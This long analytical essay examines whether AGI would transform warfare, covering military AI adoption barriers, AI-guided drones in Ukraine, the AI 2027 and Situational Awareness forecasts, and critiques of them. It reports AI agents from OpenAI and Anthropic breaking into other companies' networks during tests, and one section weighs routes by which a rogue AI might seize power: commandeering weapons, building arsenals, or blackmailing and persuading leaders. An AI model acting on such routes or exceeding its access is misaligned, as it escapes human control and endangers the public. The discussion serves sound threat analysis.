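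In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, host Jordan Schneider interviewed Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, and Michael Horowitz, who served under President Biden as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. Schneider asked about AI executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alex Wang, a founder of Scale AI, who he said expected that war would never be the same after one nation achieved AGI. Horowitz and Joshi were therefore answering a claim common in Silicon Valley, rather than Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo and colleagues in particular. Remarks about the Chinese company DeepSeek and about three years of American help for Ukraine suggest that they spoke in 2025, perhaps before *AI 2027* appeared.

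### From breakthrough to weapon

Horowitz questions two assumptions behind the executives' claim. The first is that AGI either exists or doesn't, and that its arrival would immediately solve problems that armed forces have struggled with for years. He thinks AI may instead keep improving without a clear moment of arrival, partly because people stop calling something AI once computers can do it. The second is that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption, which he says the history of military innovation contradicts.

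His first point only slightly weakens the forecasts. *AI 2027* describes capability rising over most of a year, with no single moment of arrival, and the military consequences follow from the speed of that rise.

The second point is harder to answer. Horowitz worries that American companies will lead the world in AI breakthroughs while the government lags in using them because of old bureaucracy, budget rules and relations between the president and Congress. China might reach the same AI later but put it to use sooner. Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to have a lead of perhaps two years. If China needed two years less than the United States to put a given system into service, both countries would field it at the same time, and the lead would give no advantage on the battlefield.

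Schneider asked Horowitz what test result would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz thought the comparison was wrong because he considers AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine. Such technologies strengthen a country directly, when people build things that use them, and indirectly, when a richer economy can spend more on its armed forces. He doesn't know whether the military returns rise in proportion to how advanced the AI is.

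Horowitz does allow for surprises on the scale that Aschenbrenner imagines. If AGI meant instant access to 10,000 Einsteins who never got tired, he would expect many breakthroughs. His examples include materials that make weapons harder to see on radar, batteries good enough for directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and ocean sensors that offer new ways to counter submarines, which would matter a great deal for nuclear deterrence. But he thinks nobody can predict which breakthroughs will come or when, and armed forces can't train for a weapon that nobody has described yet.

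### Guided drones in Ukraine

Joshi prefers to look at particular uses, which he sorts into intelligence, autonomy and support for commanders' decisions. His best example of autonomy is terminal guidance in Ukraine. The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by live video, but jamming often cuts the radio link near the target. With terminal guidance, software on the drone recognizes the target and steers the last stretch. Joshi says companies began with the final 100 to 300 meters, and some systems now cover up to 2 kilometers, which is beyond the range of any plausible local jammer.

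Drone operators told Joshi that a highly trained member of an elite unit might hit the target 70 to 75 percent of the time, and an average pilot perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With AI guidance, the rate exceeds 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. Joshi thinks this could matter enormously to Europe's small armies, which have few reserves and would have little time to train replacements in a war.

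Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who is now a research scholar at GovAI, cites similar figures in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research organization. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) takes them from a March 2025 report by CSIS, another research group, which found that AI assistance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Steckler adds that the strikes remain imprecise, so a drone that reaches its target may still do less damage than intended.

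At a hit rate of 17.5 percent, a unit uses nearly six drones for each hit, and at 80 percent it uses 1.25. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. If the drone itself costs $500, an invented but plausible figure, adding a module cuts the cost of a hit from about $2,860 to about $1,000.

None of this requires AGI, and it partly supports both sides of the argument about adoption. Horowitz says the case for using autonomy against jamming had been obvious for decades, and Steckler points out that American weapons have long had automatic target recognition and terminal guidance. Yet cheap versions reached the front in large numbers only when a war created the need for them. Ukraine then moved quickly. Steckler reports that it cut the time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

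The war in Ukraine also complicates Aschenbrenner's picture of vast drone swarms. When Joshi said readers often ask him where the promised swarms are, Horowitz answered that coordinating drones must exchange signals, which an enemy can jam or hack. One person might instead oversee 50 weapons that each find their own way over the last two kilometers. Coordination is even harder underwater, where radio waves barely travel. Horowitz granted that this is the kind of scientific problem people would want a very advanced AI to solve.

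### Using the AI that already exists

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn drew a lesson for national policy in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. According to AllMind's summary, they think the limits of current AI make superintelligence unlikely in the near term. They want the United States to stop chasing it and to spread existing AI quickly through government and industry, as China is doing.

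The case for adopting AI now doesn't depend on their doubt about superintelligence. Someone who expected superintelligence in two years might still want soldiers to practice with today's systems, because a force that had already changed its training and networks could absorb better systems sooner. Adopting today's systems and pursuing superintelligence conflict only when they compete for money, chips or skilled people.

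Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said it might take several decades to reach what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", the point at which fighting becomes too fast for people to control. He gave a similar estimate for large swarms of cooperating drones. He compared the process to how cars gained cruise control, lane keeping and automatic braking on the way to driving themselves.

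Scharre says that in most tactical revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version. Armies had to work out how to use tanks and airplanes. They also have to trust their weapons. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had air defenses that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves once the crew switches them on. Forces have rarely used these automatic modes in combat, and in 2003 Patriot air defense batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents.

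But Scharre also describes how change could come sooner. Armed forces are conservative partly because they can't be sure what works until they fight, and results in battle ultimately determine what they adopt. If a rival gains speed by handing decisions to machines, others may feel they have to follow even if they distrust the machines. In estimating decades, he assumes progress roughly as gradual as that of cars. A country facing an opponent with far better AI, as in the forecasts, would be under much more pressure to change than any car maker.

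### Eight barriers in the American military

Steckler examined why the American military adopts AI slowly. He sorted the obstacles into eight groups and used autonomous drones as his main case. He drew on his own service and on interviews with people from the Defense Department, the Ukrainian armed forces, defense companies and universities. He mentioned neither AI 2027 nor Situational Awareness by name. The optimists he had in mind included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wants an "AI-first" force, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has compared AI's effect on war to that of nuclear weapons.

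Steckler's interviews and cases show how delays happen, but they can't establish how long a typical delay lasts, since he chose many of the cases because something went wrong. Some are still hard to dismiss. The Army began developing a new physical fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025, after years of trials, logistical trouble and intervention by Congress. Steckler doubts that an organization that took twelve years to change a fitness test will quickly change how it fights.

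The longest example is the Army's pairing of drones with Apache attack helicopters. A task force used the pairing in Iraq in 2006, and a commander said the share of successful missions rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an older surveillance drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather the Apache could handle. Officers treated it as an extra lookout for the pilots. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war, yet the Army kept the program until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army gained almost nothing from the Shadow effort, even though it had bought the equipment and ordered units to use it.

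Buying the right equipment is difficult too. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost roughly $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost under $1,000. Officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that it had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and contracting methods.

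The Pentagon has since abolished its formal process for defining what weapons it needed, and put groups of weapons under single executives. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, welcomes the removal of such obstacles but says that spreading AI beyond a few early-adopting offices is harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that the Pentagon's decision to move its AI leadership into the research and development office could make matters worse, because it might suggest to the rest of the military that AI isn't ready for use.

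A better purchasing system would still be limited by what factories can produce. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. The United States relies on China for batteries, rare earth minerals and other drone parts, but its weapons rules restrict Chinese components. One manufacturer told reporters that this made building drones in America "literally 100 times more expensive". American wages are also about ten times those in Ukraine.

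Testing the machines also takes time. The Navy hired Northrop Grumman in 2012 to develop the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. It flew the next year, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Ukraine can move much faster because its drones are cheap enough to abandon. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. This approach works less well for a machine that chooses its own targets near friendly troops.

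Crews may refuse to use a new system even after it has been tested. In 2024, during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. Uncrewed aircraft also need airspace, radio frequencies and maintenance. As long as a person has to approve an attack, the time needed for approval limits how quickly it can happen. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

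Software has spread faster than drones. Image recognition raised the number of targets that Maven, a system that helps the military find targets, could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. An official said the figure reached 5,000 after Maven added Claude, Anthropic's language model. In the first 38 days of its war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, an average of about 340 a day. The software could therefore process about 15 times as many targets as the military hit. The gap may partly reflect a shortage of aircraft, bombs or approvals, and partly a shortage of targets worth hitting. Either way, faster software would have added little. Steckler himself says the strikes brought no strategic success.

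He reports one success that counts against a strict version of his argument. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a contract of only $30 million for a low-cost attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The American military can evidently move quickly when the design already exists, the machine is simple and few offices have to agree.

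### Whether an AI could seize an army

In October 2026, Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* used the same experience to argue against the idea that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by force, a view he considers widespread in AI safety circles. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote about it after investigating an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and mentions similar accounts by Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman. This view is much closer to the race ending of *AI 2027* than to Aschenbrenner's argument, in which a government remains in charge of the AI that wins the war.

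As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. People operate the equipment, guards protect it, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. He was one commander among hundreds, in a military with more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad.

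This is good evidence that hackers could not switch an army off, but weaker evidence that the army could keep fighting. Helicopters need fuel and spare parts, and the companies that deliver them depend on computers and electricity. An AI that controlled both could ground many of Steckler's Apaches within weeks without damaging them. But it would have to keep that control while people tried to take it back, and soldiers have plenty of practice working without good communications.

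Steckler describes three ways an AI could gain what he calls hard power, one of which is to seize the weapons that armed forces already have. He argues that the military would first have to replace much of its equipment with machines that an AI can operate. Most of its current drones need a pilot, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Replacement is slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

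Alternatively, the AI could build an arsenal in its own factories, in automated factories it had taken over, or with the help of people it had persuaded. Steckler expects the physical obstacles to take a long time to overcome, and the public and governments to become more alert to the danger in the meantime. The shortages of batteries, minerals and basic chips he described in his Carnegie study would hinder an AI as much as they hinder the Pentagon, at least at first.

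An AI could also get armed forces to stand down. It might threaten, blackmail or persuade political and military leaders, or gain control of a weapon nobody would dare resist, such as the nuclear arsenal. Leaders who gave in would still need their subordinates to obey a strange order, and the nuclear safeguards that Fearon describes would make it harder to seize the arsenal directly. But slow procurement does not protect against blackmail or persuasion, and the AI systems in *AI 2027* rely heavily on persuasion.

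Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he thinks a takeover is improbable because it would require many unlikely events to happen together. A list of obstacles can't settle the matter, though, without some view of how well a superintelligence would do at each. Suppose there are three independent routes to a takeover, each requiring five independent events with even odds. Each route would then work about 3 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one worked would be about 9 percent. If a far more capable AI raised the odds of each event to 90 percent, those figures would rise to 59 percent and 93 percent.

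His two works are also in tension. In the Carnegie study, he wants the military to adopt AI faster because he fears that China will adopt it first. In the essay, old, unnetworked equipment protects the country from its own AI systems. Each new AI-operated weapon would remove a little of that protection. He would address this partly by preserving human authority over the use of force, which would also slow the weapons down.

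### What superhuman planners could speed up

AI 2027 accepts part of this criticism in advance. In its scenario, bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026. Change comes faster in 2028 because superintelligence does the planning, robots do much of the work, and governments that fear each other remove the usual delays. The timetable assumes special economic zones without normal permits and factories that convert at wartime speed.

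On this account, Steckler's cases are evidence about organizations in which people do all the thinking. A superhuman engineer could shrink the computers and sensors that a drone has to carry, make different systems work together, and write training for every unit at once. It could simulate thousands of battles before anyone built a prototype. Many of the barriers in the Carnegie study result from a shortage of expertise or attention, and superintelligence would supply large amounts of both.

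Emergency powers would remove much of the remaining obstruction. Steckler himself expects political and bureaucratic resistance to give way early in a total war against an equal opponent. After Pearl Harbor, the United States set up its War Production Board within weeks. But he is describing a country already under attack, while in *AI 2027* both governments have to act this boldly in peacetime because of what they believe about AI.

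| Barrier | In a total war, according to Steckler | With the AI and powers assumed in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain | Mostly solved, if the AI is as capable as the story supposes |
| Culture | Resistance at first, then change under pressure | New robot forces need fewer converts, but leaders must trust the AI |
| Bureaucracy | Speeds up along with politics | Emergency powers remove most of it |
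| Politics | Among the first obstacles to fall | Falls if leaders accept the threat before a war |
| Industry | Output rises, but shortages of minerals, batteries and basic chips persist | Planning improves; the story assumes the speed of construction |
| Testing | Faster, with some minimum standard of reliability | Simulation helps, but the enemy's behavior stays uncertain |
| Integration | Complex however urgent the war | Easier for new forces than for existing units |
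| Human approval | Faster in places, but commanders keep their authority | Disappears if governments give that authority to AI |

*AI 2027* makes its largest assumptions about industry. In the story, the special economic zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Output would have to double about every eight weeks if they had started the year at 10,000 a month, or about every five weeks if they had started at 1,000. Existing car plants and spare capacity might supply the first few doublings. After that, the makers of motors, batteries and chips would have to grow at a similar rate, as would the mines and refineries that supply them. Better planning reduces waste and helps manufacturers replace scarce materials, but a new mine or chip plant still takes time to build, even with robots in the workforce.

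Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, makes this objection to *AI 2027*. He is a physicist and science fiction writer with no military background, and he has always assumed that machines could surpass people. In his view, writers of extinction scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer to hack or a chessboard on which the smarter player must win. Moving enough material around the globe to build a civilization of machines would take a long time however clever the planner was. He is right that even a very intelligent planner would still have to move the material. How much time intelligence would save is an open question, and the *AI 2027* scenario depends on it saving a great deal.

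Steckler notes that the United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War and still rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete. Engine trouble destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. Superhuman engineers might well have found the fault earlier, but they would still have needed to run engines and fly aircraft, and those tests take time.

Cyber operations avoid most of these delays. The computers already exist, the targets are already on networks, and a new technique can spread in minutes. Both forecasts rely on hacking, *Situational Awareness* in its claim about a lead of mere months and *AI 2027* in its account of Agent-2. The fitness test and the Fire Scout have little bearing on those parts of the forecasts.

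Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people tend to overestimate "magic cyber weapons" that can break into any network on demand. Well-defended networks already face constant attack, and Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, was very hard to carry out. These doubts were among his reasons for questioning whether a country would attack a rival close to AGI. But Stuxnet was the work of human teams, so its difficulty is weaker evidence about what a superhuman team could do. Keeping equipment disconnected is a better defense, and in *AI 2027* a closed-off zone limits the damage from American cyberattacks on DeepCent.

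A cyberattack could still blind an opponent for a time. To turn that into a decisive military advantage, the attacker would have to destroy or capture something before the victim recovered, using forces that already existed and had trained for the job. A country whose military adopted AI slowly would have to use the ships and aircraft it had when the AI arrived. A surprise attack with conventional weapons would remain possible, but conquering or disarming a great power within months would be much less plausible.

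Biological weapons, which the race ending of *AI 2027* relies on, are the exception to this argument. A laboratory can make them without a robot industry, and releasing them doesn't require a retrained army or a warship captain's consent.

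## The argument that the forecasts misunderstand war and exaggerate the threat

Even if an army could start using superhuman AI overnight, someone would still have to decide what to fight for, how much to risk and when to stop. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) argues that people will keep making those decisions, and that stories of superintelligence deciding wars misunderstand what war is. The essay was published by Perry World House, and its author, Jon Lindsay, teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech.

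He quotes Aschenbrenner's claim of a "decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and the passage in *AI 2027* where defense officials ask whether AI could undermine deterrence or leave an opponent blind. He takes that passage as a compact statement of fears that many defense thinkers share, though he calls the scenario speculative science fiction. He doesn't examine either text's reasoning about submarines, drones or hacking, because he thinks the forecasters went wrong earlier, in their assumptions about intelligence and politics.

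### Human judgment

Officers often describe combat decisions as an OODA loop, short for observe, orient, decide and act. Lindsay agrees that machines have taken over much of it. Sensors observe more than ever, automated weapons act quickly and precisely at long range, and AI uses statistics to fill in missing data. But he thinks that judgment, which includes goals, values, preferences and morals, guides the whole loop. In his view, machines can't supply that judgment, and it is as much a human task today as it was in the Bronze Age.

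Suppose an AI estimates a 70 percent chance that a truck is carrying a missile. The commander still has to weigh the harm of hitting a harmless truck against the harm of letting a missile escape. If the two are equally bad, it makes sense to fire when the chance is above 50 percent. If hitting a harmless truck is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80 percent and the commander should hold fire. Better sensors can change the 70 percent, but the four-to-one ratio depends on what the war is about and what the country is willing to do to win it.

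Lindsay concludes that automated warfare will depend on people even more than earlier warfare did, because someone must decide what to do with each additional prediction. American pilots in Steckler's study waited up to an hour for this kind of decision when they needed clearance to fire.

Aschenbrenner could accept most of this. In his account, a government sets the goals and superintelligence carries them out, so human judgment would keep the government from using its advantage only if that judgment were too slow or too poor. A leader can also set the ratio once, in advance, and have machines apply it to a million trucks. That would be fast, but it might be reckless because the right ratio changes with the crisis.

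*AI 2027* conflicts with Lindsay more directly, because the leaders in its scenario hand over judgment to AI too. Lindsay borrows his reply from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of language models because they can't make moral or institutional commitments to the people around them. But a government might trust a system without commitments, especially if it gives excellent advice for a year or two.

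A machine can also do harm without caring about anything. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. He compares the break-ins to a guided missile veering off course after launch, and objects to people who see them as a sign of bad intentions. The comparison is fair, but it offers little reassurance about giving such systems more weapons.

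### War as bargaining

Lindsay also describes war as a costly bargaining process, an idea Fearon set out in its standard form in 1995. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so there is usually some settlement both would prefer to war. States fight anyway when they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, or when one of them can't be trusted to keep the deal. Fearon's defense of nuclear deterrence relies on similar reasoning.

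In a hypothetical example of what a lead in AI would change, two countries, A and B, dispute something worth 100 to each, and the winner of a war would take all of it.

| Situation | What A expects from war | What B expects from war | Share for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds; war costs each side 20 | 30 | 30 | Between 30 and 70 |
| A has a 95% chance of winning; war costs each side 20 | 75 | −15 | Between 75 and 100 |
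| A has a 95% chance of winning; war costs A 200 and B 20 | −105 | −15 | Anything from 0 to 100 |

In the second case the two countries are still bargaining, but B now has to give up most of what it wants. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for this when they predict that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. Aschenbrenner also expects the United States to offer China terms once it is clearly winning. So Lindsay's description of war doesn't imply that a large lead would be indecisive.

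The third case is the auction between nuclear powers that Fearon describes. B would probably lose a war, but A would rather concede everything than fight, so any division is possible. Superintelligence would have to reduce the harm A would suffer in a war as well as raise A's chance of winning.

### Limited wars

The same reasoning applies to wars in which nobody uses nuclear weapons. A student of international relations, in an online reply to Aschenbrenner, cited the war in Afghanistan to argue that superior technology is seldom enough to win. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban, but it withdrew in 2021 after twenty years of fighting, at a cost often estimated at $2.3 trillion, and the Taliban returned to power. Total wars such as the two World Wars are rare. Most wars are limited, meaning that a state commits only part of its strength to a particular political aim.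 In a limited war, the stronger side often loses because it cares less than its opponent and stops fighting.

Aschenbrenner's own example, the Gulf War of 1991, shows some of the difficulty. The American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and then spent years fighting an insurgency. Better weapons decided the battles in both wars, but they didn't produce a government that Iraqis would accept, which the second war turned out to require. Steckler's judgment of the American strikes on Iran fits the same pattern.

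But Aschenbrenner is writing about a contest in which each side believes its survival is at stake. Neither would lack political will, and the online critic accepts that technology would be critical in a total war. The critic replies that such a war is too unlikely to base a whole national strategy on, and that visibly preparing for one would make it more likely. The first argument is weaker, because governments sensibly prepare for unlikely wars when losing would be catastrophic, as they have done with nuclear weapons for decades.

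Superintelligence might also make limited wars easier to sustain. A democracy that sent robots instead of soldiers could fight for longer before voters lost patience, and a richer country could more easily afford the war. If the Afghan war had cost a tenth as much and killed no Americans, it might have gone on for another twenty years. But nothing in *Situational Awareness* suggests how it would have produced a stable government.

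This matters for Aschenbrenner's hope that the winner of the race will impose a nonproliferation regime for AI. In 1998, when the United States had no military equal, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons despite American pressure. The United States could have bombed their test sites but did not want to start a war over the tests. A superintelligence might offer quieter ways to stop a rival's program, such as sabotage, but the government would still have to decide each time whether stopping a program was worth the risk of retaliation.

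The limited-war objection is weaker against *AI 2027*, in which no government conquers another and China's government falls for reasons largely unrelated to political will in Washington.

### A chance of "approximately zero"

Lindsay puts the chance that AGI will appear in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", and admits that this is an unpopular opinion. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is much more demanding than matching people in most areas. He grants that AI systems already beat people at many specific tasks, and expects them to beat people at more.

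A second invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose human thinking is divided into 100 areas, and by some date a system has a 95 percent chance of doing well enough in each, independently of the others. It would then have about a 0.6 percent chance of succeeding in all 100 and about a 99 percent chance of succeeding in at least 90. Real abilities tend to rise together, which would narrow the gap, but someone could share Lindsay's near-zero estimate for the strict definition and still think the looser one is quite likely to be met.

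His estimate contradicts *AI 2027*, which defines superintelligence almost as strictly as he defines AGI and has it arrive in both endings. The estimate contradicts the military claims much less, because a system could find submarines, break into networks and design interceptors without surpassing people at unrelated tasks such as raising children or running a parish. Neither forecast requires an AI that is best at everything before the balance of power begins to shift.

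Lindsay gives a philosophical reason for his estimate. He thinks AGI stories misunderstand what people are, and that a machine without a stake in the world can't have the whole of human intelligence, though he says he can't do justice to such questions in a short essay. But the forecasters define their milestones by performance, so a system that does the work of an AI researcher has reached the milestone, whatever else it lacks. People who doubt the dates on more practical grounds, as Kannegieter (2024) did in *AI Timelines and National Security*, don't need to settle what intelligence is.

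Lindsay also argues that the wider discussion is contradictory. He cites Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others, which claims that AI will leave leaders unable to trust their most solid intelligence, but also that machines will be able to kill people with little uncertainty. Lindsay compares this to the principle of explosion in logic, by which anything follows from a contradiction. If AI brings order, then it is true that either AI brings order or the moon is made of cheese. If AI also doesn't bring order, it follows that the moon is made of cheese.

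Lindsay's objection resembles Fearon's complaint about Calvinball. But the two statements from Kissinger's book can both be true. A missile may hit what an officer aims it at even if the officer has been badly misinformed about the target. Lindsay doesn't show that either Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo and colleagues contradict themselves in the strict sense his comparison requires.

### Who profits from the fear

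Lindsay suspects that many people who talk about AGI don't much care whether what they say is true. The "scatology" in his title refers to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth to hide it. Lindsay thinks language models produce bullshit automatically, but he worries more about people in industry and government who have reasons to produce it.

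Promises of paradise and warnings of apocalypse both help to sell AI, he says, and precise-looking extrapolations like those in *AI 2027* suit people who want to exaggerate how near and how severe the threat is. He cites forecasts from Morgan Stanley that investment in American data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and from McKinsey that it will exceed $5 trillion by 2030. The companies hoping to build AGI also call for safety rules that would make it harder for newcomers to compete. Defense contractors and the offices that buy weapons can point to the risk that China or Russia will win the race for superintelligence when they ask for money.

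Aschenbrenner has an AI investment fund and stands to gain if investors and governments believe him. Lindsay doesn't mention the fund or identify any way that Kokotajlo and his colleagues profit from their scenario. His evidence concerns the market for such forecasts and doesn't show why any particular person wrote one.

A financial interest is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a threat is real. A person who profits from fear might sound the alarm 95 percent of the time if the threat were real and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. That person's warning should raise the reader's estimate only slightly, to about 23 percent, but it should never lower it. The same warning should raise the estimate to about 70 percent if it came from someone with nothing to gain, who would also sound the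 alarm 95 percent of the time if the threat were real but only 10 percent of the time if it weren't.

Readers can also check the argument themselves instead of taking anyone's word for it. Aschenbrenner's claim that sensor networks will expose submarines depends on the physics, regardless of anyone's financial interests, and Fearon answers it on the physics. Lindsay's charge of indifference to the truth fits Kokotajlo and colleagues particularly badly, since they posted a correction about their dates two days before his essay came out.

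Some of the people warning about AI have also made sacrifices to do so. Biddle quotes Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that this was not a marketing stunt. His sincerity doesn't make him right, but greed is a poor explanation for his resignation.

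In November 2025, Lindsay thought AI was probably in the mania phase of a bubble, and that a financial crisis after a rapid retreat from AI could damage global security more than any intelligence explosion. He was also more worried about the politics of 2027 than about AGI, partly because China's military preparations for Taiwan would be maturing. Aschenbrenner had also noted that this timing coincided with his forecast for AGI. Both think the late 2020s could be dangerous around Taiwan, but Lindsay's concern doesn't depend on superintelligence.

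### Whether the warnings feed the race

Lindsay calls this kind of exaggeration securitization. His example is cyber conflict, where officials and companies have exaggerated the danger of catastrophic attacks and drawn attention away from ordinary espionage, which is far more common. Scholars of international relations use the term more broadly, to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified, whether or not the threat is real. They ask who persuades the public that something is a matter of security, and whose survival is supposed to be at stake.

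The political scientist Nathan Sears asked the second question about dangers to all of humanity. In his 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, he examined ten attempts to have governments treat something as a common threat, including atomic weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and AI. He found that they tended to fail when the great powers came to see the issue as a matter of national survival rather than a common threat. In the first and clearest case, the United States proposed in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and each government decided that falling behind the other was the greater danger.

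In July 2024 an online critic argued that *Situational Awareness* was helping to create the race it describes. The paper tells Americans that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that China is the rival to beat. If American officials accept this, the critic argued, they will speed up the work, hide it and stop sharing safety research. Chinese officials will notice and do the same. Each government can then point to the other's program as proof that it was right to hurry, even if neither had planned to race.

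The critic's argument also casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the democracies' lead for safety work. A government that has believed for years that its survival depends entirely on its lead may not want to give up any of it. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and the project continued after American investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Officials who fear losing also tend to underrate their own position. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead.

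But Sears's cases can't easily show that the framing causes the failure. States that already distrust each other are more likely to describe a new technology in national terms, and also less likely to cooperate over it. The ozone hole, one of the successes, was an easier problem because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the harmful chemicals and no government thought that giving them up would make it lose a war. National interest can also lead to cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons largely because neither wanted more nuclear rivals.

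Aschenbrenner would say that the race doesn't depend on his essay, because China would pursue superintelligence anyway and American restraint would let it win. The critic doesn't refute this claim about China's intentions, but fairly complains that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in AI development almost without argument. Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty nearly as quickly, yet if both governments believed him about the danger, they would have an unusually strong reason to negotiate one.

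*AI 2027* is harder to criticize, because Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a prediction and recommend neither ending. That answers a complaint about their motives, but it doesn't fully answer one about the scenario's effects. An official who reads that China will steal American models in 2027 may decide to race, whatever the writers intended. But the same official would also read that the race ends with nearly everyone dead, which could frighten governments into talks as easily as into a race. Neither Lindsay nor the online critic offers evidence of which effect it has had.

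### The Chinese ship

Some critics also complain that fear of future AI draws attention away from what armed forces are doing with AI now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that when people are offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption, they are being asked to ignore data centers and "AI war machines" while technology executives grow rich. Two weeks later, also in The Intercept, Biddle similarly criticized the general alarm about rogue AI that followed the companies' disclosures, and complained that few people were putting the same questions to the Defense Department.

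Biddle's main example is an incident that CNN uncovered. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated through the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed service members were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had written it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

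The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's account. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and gave the chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. After the chatbot reached its wrong conclusion, the analyst used AI again to turn it into a finished intelligence report. CNN's sources also described similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies and said analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster.

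The account relies on four unnamed sources, one of whom told CNN the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A defense official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to checking them rigorously.

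Biddle goes further than the evidence when he writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but extinction would have required China to answer with force, the fighting to spread, and someone to use nuclear weapons on an enormous scale. In a close precedent from 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but the two countries came nowhere near war. The affair also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

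Still, the ship is good evidence for Lindsay's less dramatic worries about miscalculation, too much faith in automated systems, and officers who depend on AI too heavily to think for themselves. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, similarly warn that present systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. None of this requires a machine that outthinks its users, and in the ship's case the analyst only had to trust an answer that sounded confident.

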